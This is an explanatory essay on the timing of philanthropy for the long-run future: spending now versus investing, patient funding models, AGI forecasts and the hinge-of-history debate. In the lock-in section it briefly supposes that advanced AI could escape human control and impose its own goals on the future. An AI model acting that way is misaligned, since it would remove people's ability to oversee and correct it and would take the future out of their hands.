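# Short AI timelines and the value of saving money for the long-run future

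## The choice between spending now and saving for later

Donors who want to improve the long-run future have to decide when to give as well as what to fund. A donor with $1 million could give it all away this year, for example to groups that work on AI safety or pandemic prevention, or she could buy shares, wait ten or thirty years, and give away more. This question is older than the present worry about AI, and much of the early debate about "giving now or later" concerned global poverty. AI that matches human abilities would change the choice if it arrived within a few years. The years before its arrival may be an unusually good time to influence what happens, and money kept past that point may turn out to be worthless, redundant, or, some people argue, worth more than ever.

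### Direct work and investment

Direct work means paying now for things that do good now, such as a safety researcher's salary or a shipment of bednets. Investing means giving up some good now to have more to spend later. Shares are the obvious way to invest, but the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, points out that fundraising can work the same way. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, has a lowest estimate of $6 raised for those charities per dollar it receives. A donor who funds that work ends up with more money going towards her aims, although other people hold it. The comparison with shares holds only if the new givers share similar values or would at least choose similar charities. The $6 figure also comes from the organisation itself, which MacAskill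 co-founded.

Research and training can be investments too. Toby Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and training promising students among the projects that can bring large benefits, but only after some years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within those five years at about one in five. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise be.

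Large knock-on effects don't make a gift an investment in this sense. Studies that MacAskill cites put the annual return on unconditional cash for poor families at 30 to 39%, far above what a donor can expect from the stock market, and some people have argued from such figures that giving now must be better than saving. He disagrees because the donor cannot reinvest those gains. They go to the recipients, and over time the effects spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, which he puts at about 2.25% a year. The knock-on effects make a gift more valuable, but a later gift has similar ones, so they don't determine when to give.

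### The test: G × S × H

Suppose that a dollar of direct work does a certain amount of good today. If the donor saves the dollar instead, it grows. At the later date it may or may not still be hers to use, and if it is, each unit of money will do more or less good than it does now. Saving therefore beats spending, at the margin, when

**G × S × H > 1**

G is the factor by which the saved money grows after inflation. If G is 2, a dollar saved today buys twice as much at the later date as it would now.

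S is the probability that somebody still owns the money at that date and can use it for its purpose. The risks of theft, confiscation, war and human extinction all lower S, as does the chance that the donor changes her mind and spends the money on herself. She can easily reduce that last risk by paying into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives her the tax relief at once and pays out only to registered charities.

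H is the hingeyness of the later date divided by the hingeyness of today. Hingeyness means the expected good that one unit of resources does when somebody spends it directly at a given time. H is conditional on the money still being usable, since S already includes the chance that it won't be. H also depends on what everyone else is spending by then. If other donors have paid for all the best projects, H is low no matter how important the period is.

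As an illustration, a real return of 5% a year for 20 years makes G 2.65. If S is 0.3 and H is 1, meaning the later date is as good a time to spend as today, the product is about 0.8. Saving the donor's $1 million would then do as much good in expectation as spending $800,000 now, so spending now is better. If S is 0.6 instead, the product is about 1.6 and saving is better. The break-even value of S is 0.38. Someone who agreed with the donor about markets and the importance of the coming decades could still reach the opposite decision because they were more pessimistic about whether the money will survive.

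S was rarely a problem in the older debate. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used a discount of 0.1% a year to account for the possibility of human extinction. That makes S about 0.98 over 20 years, and MacAskill accordingly treats catastrophes of this kind as only a mild reason to give now. If AI timelines are short, S can no longer be assumed to be so close to 1.

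MacAskill similarly separates the amount of money a donor will have from the quality of the opportunities she will find. The amount depends on investment returns, taxes, weakness of will and the risk of catastrophe. It gets most of the attention, but he suspects that it matters less. Thirty years at 5% multiplies a gift by only 4.3, and at 7% by about 7.5, whereas charitable programmes can differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of tens or hundreds. Saving a life through bednets costs about $3,500 on the estimate he uses, compared with about $7 million through marginal US government spending. This is a good reason to take H seriously, but the example compares two programmes that exist at the same time. It shows how much a donor could gain from learning something new, but not how likely such discoveries are, which MacAskill grants is difficult to know.

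He also uses a toy model to show that waiting can be better than giving at once, even when opportunities are getting worse. The best available project starts with a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new project with a value of 2 appears, and if none does, the best existing project loses a fifth of its value. A donor who waits for the new project has a 52% chance of seeing it within seven years. Her expected value is then 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than she would get by giving at once. The model leaves out investment returns, which would favor waiting, and the risk of losing the money, which would favor giving at once. It does show that H may be higher for a donor who can choose when to give than for one who has fixed a date in advance.

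The formula assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. This is roughly true for $1 million in a large field, but not for a foundation that supplies much of a field's budget. Such a foundation will usually want to spend some of its capital and save the rest. G, S and H must also describe the same future. An AI boom might make the donor's shares rise sharply while also enriching many other people, who then fund the projects she had in mind. Multiplying G from that future by H from a future without a boom would overstate the value of saving.

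Much of the disagreement about saving arises because people emphasize different factors. The case for patient philanthropy, which means investing for decades or longer, relies on G. The dispute over whether the present is an unusually influential time is about H. People who prioritize preventing suffering count a different kind of good.

### AGI and the risks around it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The boundary is vague, and Ord compares crossing it to walking up into a cloud. The hikers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives, and a short timeline puts most of the probability within about ten years. Many people with short timelines also expect an intelligence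 explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions control the future and nobody can change them. Money might still buy comfort after that, but almost no influence, so H would be close to zero. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's value. It affects the test in two ways, because extinction would leave nobody to spend the savings, and the chance of preventing it is a large part of what makes early money valuable. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth, which a civilisation could cause even if it avoided extinction and flourished by many measures.

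### Where forecasts of AGI stand

The shortest AI timelines became shorter in November 2026, after a report by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Within a week, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers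 without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. That is a higher bar than AGI. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a much narrower milestone, AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than do without it.

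The heads of AI companies name similar years. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI may be two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027", but *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) objects that nobody can score this in a year's time because the report doesn't define AGI. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition for including robotics, which could delay the date. It also notes that the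 definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually keen on AI.

Other forecasters expect AGI decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert puts AGI at 2050. The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. The 2050 figure therefore assumes that AGI comes this century, and it is the date when the panel would agree, which may be later than when the technology arrives. Lee summarises the panel's definition as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The survey closed in May, half a year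 before METR's report. Ord's forecast falls in between, with a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. But he thinks the median is the wrong thing to look at, because his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Recent track records count against the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. The evidence behind the November shift is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important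 Charts in AI are Wrong*, presents contrary evidence from figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. Models there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the models' favour) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concedes that exponential growth can close a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, so his case rests more on his finding that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift towards shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

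A donor who invests $1 million at the end of 2026 for 20 years would get it back in 2046. If the expert panel's median forecast is right, AGI would still be four years away, and she could estimate G, S and H much as donors always have. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, her money will have grown by about 10% by then, and its value over the remaining 18 years will depend on how AGI affects markets, property and the chance of influencing anything.

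## How savings grow, and the case for waiting

At 5% a year after inflation, a donor's money would grow to about 17,000 times its original value in 200 years. MacAskill (2020) uses this figure in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* to explain why people who care about the long-run future have a reason to wait before spending. If civilisation might last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries takes up only a tiny part of the future they want to improve, and their successors would have far more to spend on the rest.

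The result depends heavily on the rate of return. Founders Pledge, a London organisation that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, says in *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) that US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century. At 7%, money grows about 750,000-fold in 200 years, 43 times as much as at 5%. But the United States had one of the most successful stock markets of the 20th century, and nobody could have been sure of that in 1900. Investors in Russia and China lost their holdings in communist revolutions.

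How much the money can achieve also depends on how rich everyone else has become. If shares return 5% a year and the world economy grows by 4%, the economy will be about 2,500 times as large after 200 years. The fund's share of it will have grown only about sevenfold, which is MacAskill's figure for a return one percentage point above growth. The 17,000-fold increase applies to things whose price stays the same, such as a dose of an existing vaccine. The sevenfold increase is a better guide for things people compete for, such as political influence or the time of the best researchers. At these rates, a fund of $1 million would need about 1,400 years to equal 1% of the world's annual output.

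### How much to spend each year

A fund doesn't have to choose between spending everything and spending nothing. The economist Philip Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for somebody who is the only one paying for a good and wants to spread her spending over time in the best way:

**α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ**

α is the spending rate, the share of her remaining capital that she spends each year. r is the real rate of return. δ is her discount rate, meaning how much less she counts a given benefit for each year that it lies in the future. γ describes how quickly extra spending in the same year becomes less useful. Trammell assumes that returns to spending are isoelastic, so that raising spending by 1% always lowers the value of the next dollar by about γ%. If γ is 1, the next dollar is worth half as much whenever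 spending doubles, and each doubling adds the same amount of good. Economists call this logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, the value of the next dollar falls to a quarter.

Suppose r is 5%, δ is 0.5% and γ is 1.5. Then α is (7.5% − 5% + 0.5%) / 1.5, or 2%. Someone with $1 million would spend $20,000 in the first year, and both the fund and her spending would grow by 3% a year. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was spending at about this rate when MacAskill wrote *When should an effective altruist donate?*. It was spending over $200 million a year and had potential assets of $11 billion.

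If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), r drops out of the formula and the spending rate equals δ. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow faster, but it also means there will be more money later, so each later dollar does less good. With this utility function, the two effects cancel exactly. If γ is well below 1, the formula can break down. With γ at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, α is −4% and there is no best plan, because spending more slowly is always better than spending faster, but never spending at all is the worst choice.

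### Patient funders among impatient ones

Even a very patient funder should therefore spend something every year if nobody else supports her cause and γ is at least 1. Trammell's main result is that she may do better to spend nothing for decades if less patient people also support her cause.

He imagines two funders with fixed budgets who earn the same return, agree about what is worth funding, and differ only in their discount rates. The good they do in a year depends only on their total spending. The impatient funder pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient funder pays for everything after that. The patient funder thinks the cause has too much money now and will have too little later. Adding to the early spending would make the imbalance worse, so she saves all her money for later.

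Suppose the two funders have $100 million between them, of which the patient funder has $10 million. She discounts at 0.5% a year, the other funder discounts at 4%, and γ is 1. Trammell's equations then imply that she waits about 86 years. At a 5% return, she would have roughly $730 million by then. If the two had started with equal budgets, she would wait about 37 years.

The impatient funder has an advantage because she moves first. She knows the other funder will take over when her money runs out, so she can spend it faster. If both funders committed to their plans at the same time, the handover in this example would come after 107 years. When the impatient funder moves first, it comes 21 years sooner, and total spending drops from $8.8 million a year to $3.7 million at the handover.

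The patient funder waits these 86 years because her discount rate is lower than the other funder's. Compounding makes her richer in the meantime, but with logarithmic utility the length of the wait doesn't depend on the rate of return, so she would wait just as long if her money earned nothing. If both funders had the same discount rate, it wouldn't matter which of them paid in which year as long as the total was right, and she would have no particular reason to wait.

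Funders seem to differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Of the 377 people who answered a question about time preference, 44% gave future benefits the same weight as present ones, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more. Governments' published discount rates also differ. But a donor needs to know whether the other funders of her own cause are more or less patient than she is, and she can't learn that from the survey.

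The long wait is also only one possible outcome. When the funders can watch and respond to each other, Trammell finds many equilibria, including some in which both do better because they reward cooperation and punish failures to cooperate. He expects the handover if they don't coordinate in this way. He also assumes that the cause is equally worth funding in every year, apart from the effect of how much money it receives, so a patient funder in his model never misses an unusually good opportunity by waiting.

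In the model, laws that force charitable funds to pay out can hurt patient funders. A lone funder with logarithmic utility and a best spending rate of 0.5% a year would lose as much from having to spend 1% a year as from a 26% tax on her capital. Trammell shows that the loss from a minimum payout approaches a patient funder's whole budget if she holds only a tiny share of her cause's money. He uses this to criticise a 2021 bill by the US senators Angus King and Charles Grassley, which would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds, which then held almost $150 billion. His model shows that slow payouts can be rational, but the account holders may simply not have got round to giving the money away.

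The people a donor wants to help may also be impatient. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If they invested it at 7% a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion by 2126. The recipients can invest the money just as the patient donor can, so if they would rather spend it, she needs a reason to overrule them. One possible reason is that the people alive in 2126 will be different people. Parents care about their descendants but usually care more about themselves and their children, whereas the donor may want to count everyone equally. The objection is weaker against saving for AI safety or pandemic prevention, where no recipient could invest the money instead.

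### What a patient donor still has to discount

Most moral philosophers deny that a benefit matters less because it comes later. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill imagines someone hiding a bomb in a wood. Setting it to kill a child in a hundred years seems just as wrong as setting it to kill one next week. But a donor who agrees still has to discount for the hazards that lower S, the chance that her money is still usable.

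Extinction is one of them. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%, or about 0.2% a year. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's estimate, which leaves out AI, is more than a hundred times lower, at 0.13% for a century. The higher rate could hardly last, because at 0.2% a year humanity, which has already survived for some 200,000 years, would have about a one in 500 million chance of surviving another 10,000. Either the risk is lower than this or it will have to fall. A donor who expects it to fall should spend faster now and more slowly later.

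Expropriation has been rare in the countries where most of the world's investments are. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated investors across the board between 1900 and 2018, which makes the risk about 0.07% per country per year. Donors who share goals can reduce the risk further by keeping their money in different countries, so that a revolution in one would cost the group only part of its capital.

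Value drift is a bigger problem for individuals than for institutions designed to last. Surveys within effective altruism suggest that about 60% of people are still involved after four or five years, so about a tenth drop out each year. A cursory look at foundations and similar bodies from the past thousand years suggests that about 0.5% a year are lost or abandon their purpose. Even at that rate, a fund has only a 37% chance of keeping its money and purpose for 200 years.

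AI was already the most uncertain of these hazards in 2020. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, or just under 3% a year. If AGI always made saved money useless, because everyone died or nobody lacked anything money could buy, the hazard would be the same. If it rarely did, the hazard would be close to zero. For a long-lived institution, the hazards add up to a discount rate of between 0.5% and about 3.8% a year. The top of this range counts some of the extinction risk twice, since AI is one possible cause of extinction.

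These rates are still below a 5% return, so waiting increases the amount of money a donor can expect to have. At a hazard of 3.75% a year, a fund has only about a one in 2,000 chance of lasting 200 years, but it would grow 17,000-fold if it did, so G × S is still about 8. Almost all of the expected value comes from the rare cases in which the fund survives, and a small error in the yearly hazard would change the result greatly. At a hazard of 6% a year, G × S would be less than 1 after any length of time.

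Changes in the opportunities to do good could matter more than all of this, and those opportunities could get better or worse. At the most cost-effective charity identified by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the cost of doing as much good as saving one life fell from $2,066 in 2012 to $443 in 2019, after inflation. Much of the later fall happened because treating a child for parasitic worms became cheaper. Elsewhere, the best projects may already have all the money they can use. Some people include such changes in the discount rate, with guesses ranging from a 10% improvement to a 10% loss each year, but in the G × S × H test they belong in H. A donor who put them in both places would count them twice. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model or an empirical finding about how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

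### Risky returns and low interest rates

A 5% return on shares is an average, and a donor can't count on it. Suppose an investment has an even chance of quadrupling her money or leaving it unchanged. On average, she ends up with 2.5 times what she put in. With logarithmic utility, though, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed doubling, because going from 1 to 2 adds as much good as going from 2 to 4. The guaranteed amount that is as good as a gamble is called its certainty equivalent. If γ were 2, the certainty equivalent of this gamble would be only 1.6 times what she put in.

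The gap between the average and the certainty equivalent widens over time. After ten independent rounds of the same gamble, the average is about 9,500 times the original sum, while the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is 1,024 times. A donor who considers only the average can therefore greatly overrate a plan to invest in shares for centuries.

A donor with $1 million in a large field can ignore this if her investment returns are independent of other donors', since her last dollar does about as much good as her first. But if the other donors in her field also own shares, they are rich when she is, so she has the most to give when an extra dollar does the least good.

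Safe investments avoid this problem, but around 2020 they paid very little. Thirty-year US government bonds yielded 1 to 2% a year before inflation, and Austria borrowed for a century at 0.88%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people are impatient and that markets reward anyone willing to wait, because impatient people should demand higher rates to lend their money for a hundred years.

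Defenders of patience reply that a fund that lasts for centuries would earn the average rate over that whole period, not the rate in one unusual decade. Rates have since risen, and in 2025 the US government paid roughly 2.5% above inflation on its thirty-year inflation-linked bonds. At that rate, a sum would grow about 140-fold in 200 years, far less than 17,000-fold. The objection succeeds against anyone who promises the returns of the stock market without its risks. It is weaker against Trammell's argument, which is about how patient a cause's other funders are and doesn't need a high return.

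### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, wanted to put these ideas into practice. His *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020) proposed a fund that would invest all contributions by default, possibly for centuries or millennia. The fund would make a grant only when there was a strong case that this would do more for the long-run future than continuing to invest. Most charitable funds, by contrast, expect to make grants and need a reason to hold money back.

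*Investing to Give*, an October 2020 report by Founders Pledge, also gave reasons for waiting besides growth. It pointed out that later donors will know more and may find projects that nobody can think of today. They can watch for such a project and then move quickly. A reserve would also be useful in an emergency, such as the start of a severe pandemic, when normal fundraising would be too slow. These reasons don't depend on extreme compounding, so they apply over ten years as well as two hundred.

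Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021 with $1 million. The magazine Inside Philanthropy (2021) complained of an overly cold, utilitarian idea of doing good and argued that investing for the highest return can itself cause harm. The second point matters even to a strict utilitarian, because if a fund's shares help finance the problems it later pays to solve, its true return is lower than its financial return.

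Hoeijmakers's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021) set targets of $10 million and $100 million for the fund. At about $10 million, a fund can begin to make private equity investments, and at $100 million, it is large enough to pay its own costs. The fund is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

The Fund is still far from either target. By November 2024, donations of $1.97 million had grown to about $2.58 million, and Founders Pledge hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now lists a balance of $3.25 million. Investment returns alone won't close the gap in time. At 7% a year, the Fund would have about $4.6 million by late 2031. It has made one small grant a year, mainly to practise, totalling just under $12,000. The largest, $5,393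 in September 2025, went to METR. So far the managers have seen nothing they considered exceptional enough for a large grant.

In its three-year review of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, Founders Pledge acknowledged that experts had come to expect advanced AI sooner and that some donors were therefore reconsidering patient philanthropy. It advised donors who see AI as more urgent to hedge by giving to both this fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends now. Splitting makes sense for a foundation large enough to face diminishing returns, but a donor with $1,000 would do the most expected good by giving it all to whichever fund she thinks is better.

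The case for waiting needs a long horizon, fairly steady returns and a small yearly hazard, and AGI arriving soon would threaten all three. The patient funder in the example above waits 86 years, but someone who expects AGI in 2028 may have only two years of ordinary growth left. After that, a century of stock-market history may be a poor guide to returns, which could be much higher or lower. The hazard might also be far above the 3% that Metaculus forecasts implied in 2020. A 50% chance of AGI within five years is a hazard of about 13% a year. At that rate, if AGI made savings useless, a donor earning 5% would lose about 9% of her money's expected value each year she waited.

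## Hingeyness: whether some times offer more influence than others

Growth and survival determine how much money a patient donor will have. How much good each dollar does then depends on H, the hingeyness of the later date relative to today, and a large fall in H can outweigh decades of growth. If $1 million grows to $2.65 million in 20 years, as in the earlier example, but each dollar then does only a third as much good as today, the donor should have spent the money at once, even with no risk of losing it.

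The idea behind H comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity was gaining the power to transform its surroundings and itself. If it acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that there may be no other intelligent life in the observable universe, in which case people alive now might start a civilisation that lasts billions of years or prevent it from ever existing. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted in his books that we live at the hinge of history but didn't argue for it.

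### What hingeyness measures

Trammell turned Parfit's idea into a quantity. In his basic model, the expected good a donor does at a given time depends on how much she spends, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and a scale factor, which he called "hingeyness", for how good the opportunities are at that time. MacAskill thought the word too unserious and renamed it "influentialness". He defines it as the expected good one can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it.

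MacAskill's definition of influence concerns the good that people can do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential, even if she never tried. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape the whole human future, but if he couldn't have known about it, his time was pivotal but not influential.

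"Expected good" is calculated using the probabilities of the person deciding now. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of choosing the right project and that a later donor would have an 80% chance. If the right project is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to let the later donor decide. The definition leaves out investment. If investment counted, early generations would nearly always rank as more influential than later ones, because they could invest their money and pass on a larger sum to whoever lives at the best time.

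Unlike this scale factor, H also falls when other people spend more on the same cause. With the returns to spending that Trammell assumes, the two are related by

**H = (h₂ / h₁) × (x₁ / x₂)^γ**

where h is the scale factor, x is everyone's spending on the cause that year, and 1 and 2 stand for today and the later date. γ again describes how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If γ is 1, the scale factor doubles and total spending quadruples, H is only 0.5. The later period is more important, but an extra dollar does half as much good.

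Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises donors on existential risk, thinks people who debate the hinge of history neglect this crowding. Founding a field such as AI safety does far more good per person than making an established field 1% larger, so he finds it plausible that 1960 was a much better time than today for one more altruist to work on long-run risks. Crowding also means that a hinge rarely justifies spending everything at once. If returns are logarithmic, a period when the same spending does ten times as much good as usual warrants ten times the usual spending.

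### Two pictures of a present hinge

MacAskill describes two views under which the present could be a hinge. In one, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", humanity has acquired weapons that could destroy it before acquiring the wisdom to control them. On this view, nuclear weapons began the period and engineered pathogens may make it worse, but within a few centuries people will have learned to manage the danger or settled other planets.

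This picture supports spending now only if the risk of extinction is high now, will fall later, and is one that people today can do an unusual amount to reduce. If the risk stayed high for good, humanity would probably not have a long future to protect. And a donor would have no reason to spend money on a risk that nothing could reduce.

The other picture is value lock-in, which MacAskill associates mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, some technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, will let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. If the AI escapes control, its own goals will determine the future instead. Either way, almost everything that matters for the long run is decided within a few decades or a century. A time of perils could last several centuries, so a donor could save and still spend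 within it, but lock-in soon after AGI might leave her only a few years.

### The argument from base rates

MacAskill tests a bold form of Parfit's claim. He asks whether we are among the very most influential people (for instance, the top million) who will ever live, in a civilisation that eventually settles other stars.

He first estimates how likely this is before considering the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were randomly drawn from everyone who will ever exist. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland, and the same reasoning applies to influence. The Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion years, so even at a billion people per century, there would be 10,000 trillion people to come. If they settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be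 a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be 1 in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and 100 counts as decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill thinks the case that the present is a hinge is nowhere near that strong, because he says it consists of informal arguments about future events.

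MacAskill also finds the conclusion suspicious. Any order of cards from a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, but people doubt that the pack was shuffled only if the cards come out in perfect order, because a mistake or cheating is then the better explanation. Someone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history should similarly suspect her own reasoning, especially since people notice events around them more than distant ones and may want others to take extinction seriously. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who called his opportunity to destroy the feudal lords "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did defeat its rivals, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

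In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies that MacAskill tested a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was special because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time. If we knew MacAskill's version to be true, we could stop worrying about extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit wanted people to conclude.

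Mogensen shows that the starting probability is no longer tiny if the argument claims only that the expected number of future people is enormous, which is the obvious way to repair it. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, E(1/N), which can be far larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the average number of people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

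Getting from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, so Mogensen's correction doesn't show that we live at the hinge. But it shows that the most extreme numbers come from assuming survival, and a donor deciding whether to fund work on extinction risk can't make that assumption.

### Being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most of the improbability of living in the most influential century comes from being early in history. If a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who expects trillions upon trillions of people to come after her already accepts that she lives astonishingly early. If she finds this hard to believe, she should doubt that the future is long, or even that she really lives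 in an early period, since she might, for example, be in a computer simulation of one. She has much less reason to doubt that early people have unusual influence.

Even so, people who live early in a civilisation's history plausibly have more influence than those who live later. A small population on one planet can die out more easily than a civilisation spread over many star systems. A civilisation can last for billions of years only if its yearly risk of extinction becomes tiny, so people who live before that happens have more risk to reduce.

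Shlegeris also turns the argument against patient philanthropy. If money can compound for centuries, a donor living now can gain far more influence by investing than almost anyone who comes later, which would make her one of the most important people in history too. MacAskill avoids a contradiction because his definition excludes investment. But someone who distrusts every conclusion that makes her exceptional should also distrust claims for a 200-year fund, so a low prior on being exceptional doesn't favor saving over spending.

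Toby Ord rejects the uniform prior itself. Extinction rules out any later lock-in, and a lock-in may rule out later turning points, so the chance that such an event first occurs in a given century should be lower for later centuries. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that could have happened in each of n periods but never has gets a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which makes the chance for this century 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count lives rather than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to around 5%.

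MacAskill calls this a red herring. The rule's answer depends heavily on where one starts counting, and it would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. It also gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she had known that billions would follow. Ord replies that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later events of the same kind, and one person's strength doesn't prevent a stronger person from being born later. But he concedes that under his prior the event would probably have happened by now.

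Ord and MacAskill are partly estimating different things. Ord's 5% is the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill is asking whether people alive today can do more to shape the future than anyone else. If a lock-in happened this century and nobody could affect it, Ord's event would have occurred without making the century influential. Still, someone who gave Ord's method a 10% weight and MacAskill's the rest would start with a prior of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100 million, so MacAskill's conclusion depends on being very confident in one choice of prior. The long history without such an event is a reason to give Ord's method less weight.

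### Over the next thousand years

A donor can't send money to the past and may not be able to send it a million years ahead. MacAskill therefore considers a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential of the billions to hundreds of billions of people who will live over the next thousand years. He agrees that this is much more plausible before considering the evidence. If there are 100 billion such people, the prior chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 1 in 10. But he thinks the case that today matters more than the next few centuries is harder to make than the case that this millennium matters more than later ones.

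The prior matters even less to a donor choosing between spending this decade and saving for one of the next two. If she considers the three decades equally likely to be the most influential, each has a one in three chance, so she doesn't need extraordinary evidence to favor one of them.

Her decision also depends on how much more influential one decade is than another, not only on how they rank. If this decade were the most influential in history by only 10%, ten years of growth at 5% would more than make up the difference. But if it were only the hundredth most influential, yet still twice as influential as any decade she could realistically save for, spending now would be better unless her money more than doubled.

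### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on the prior. He thinks influence has grown mostly because knowledge has grown. He expects knowledge to keep growing, so he thinks later donors will probably be more influential than today's donors.

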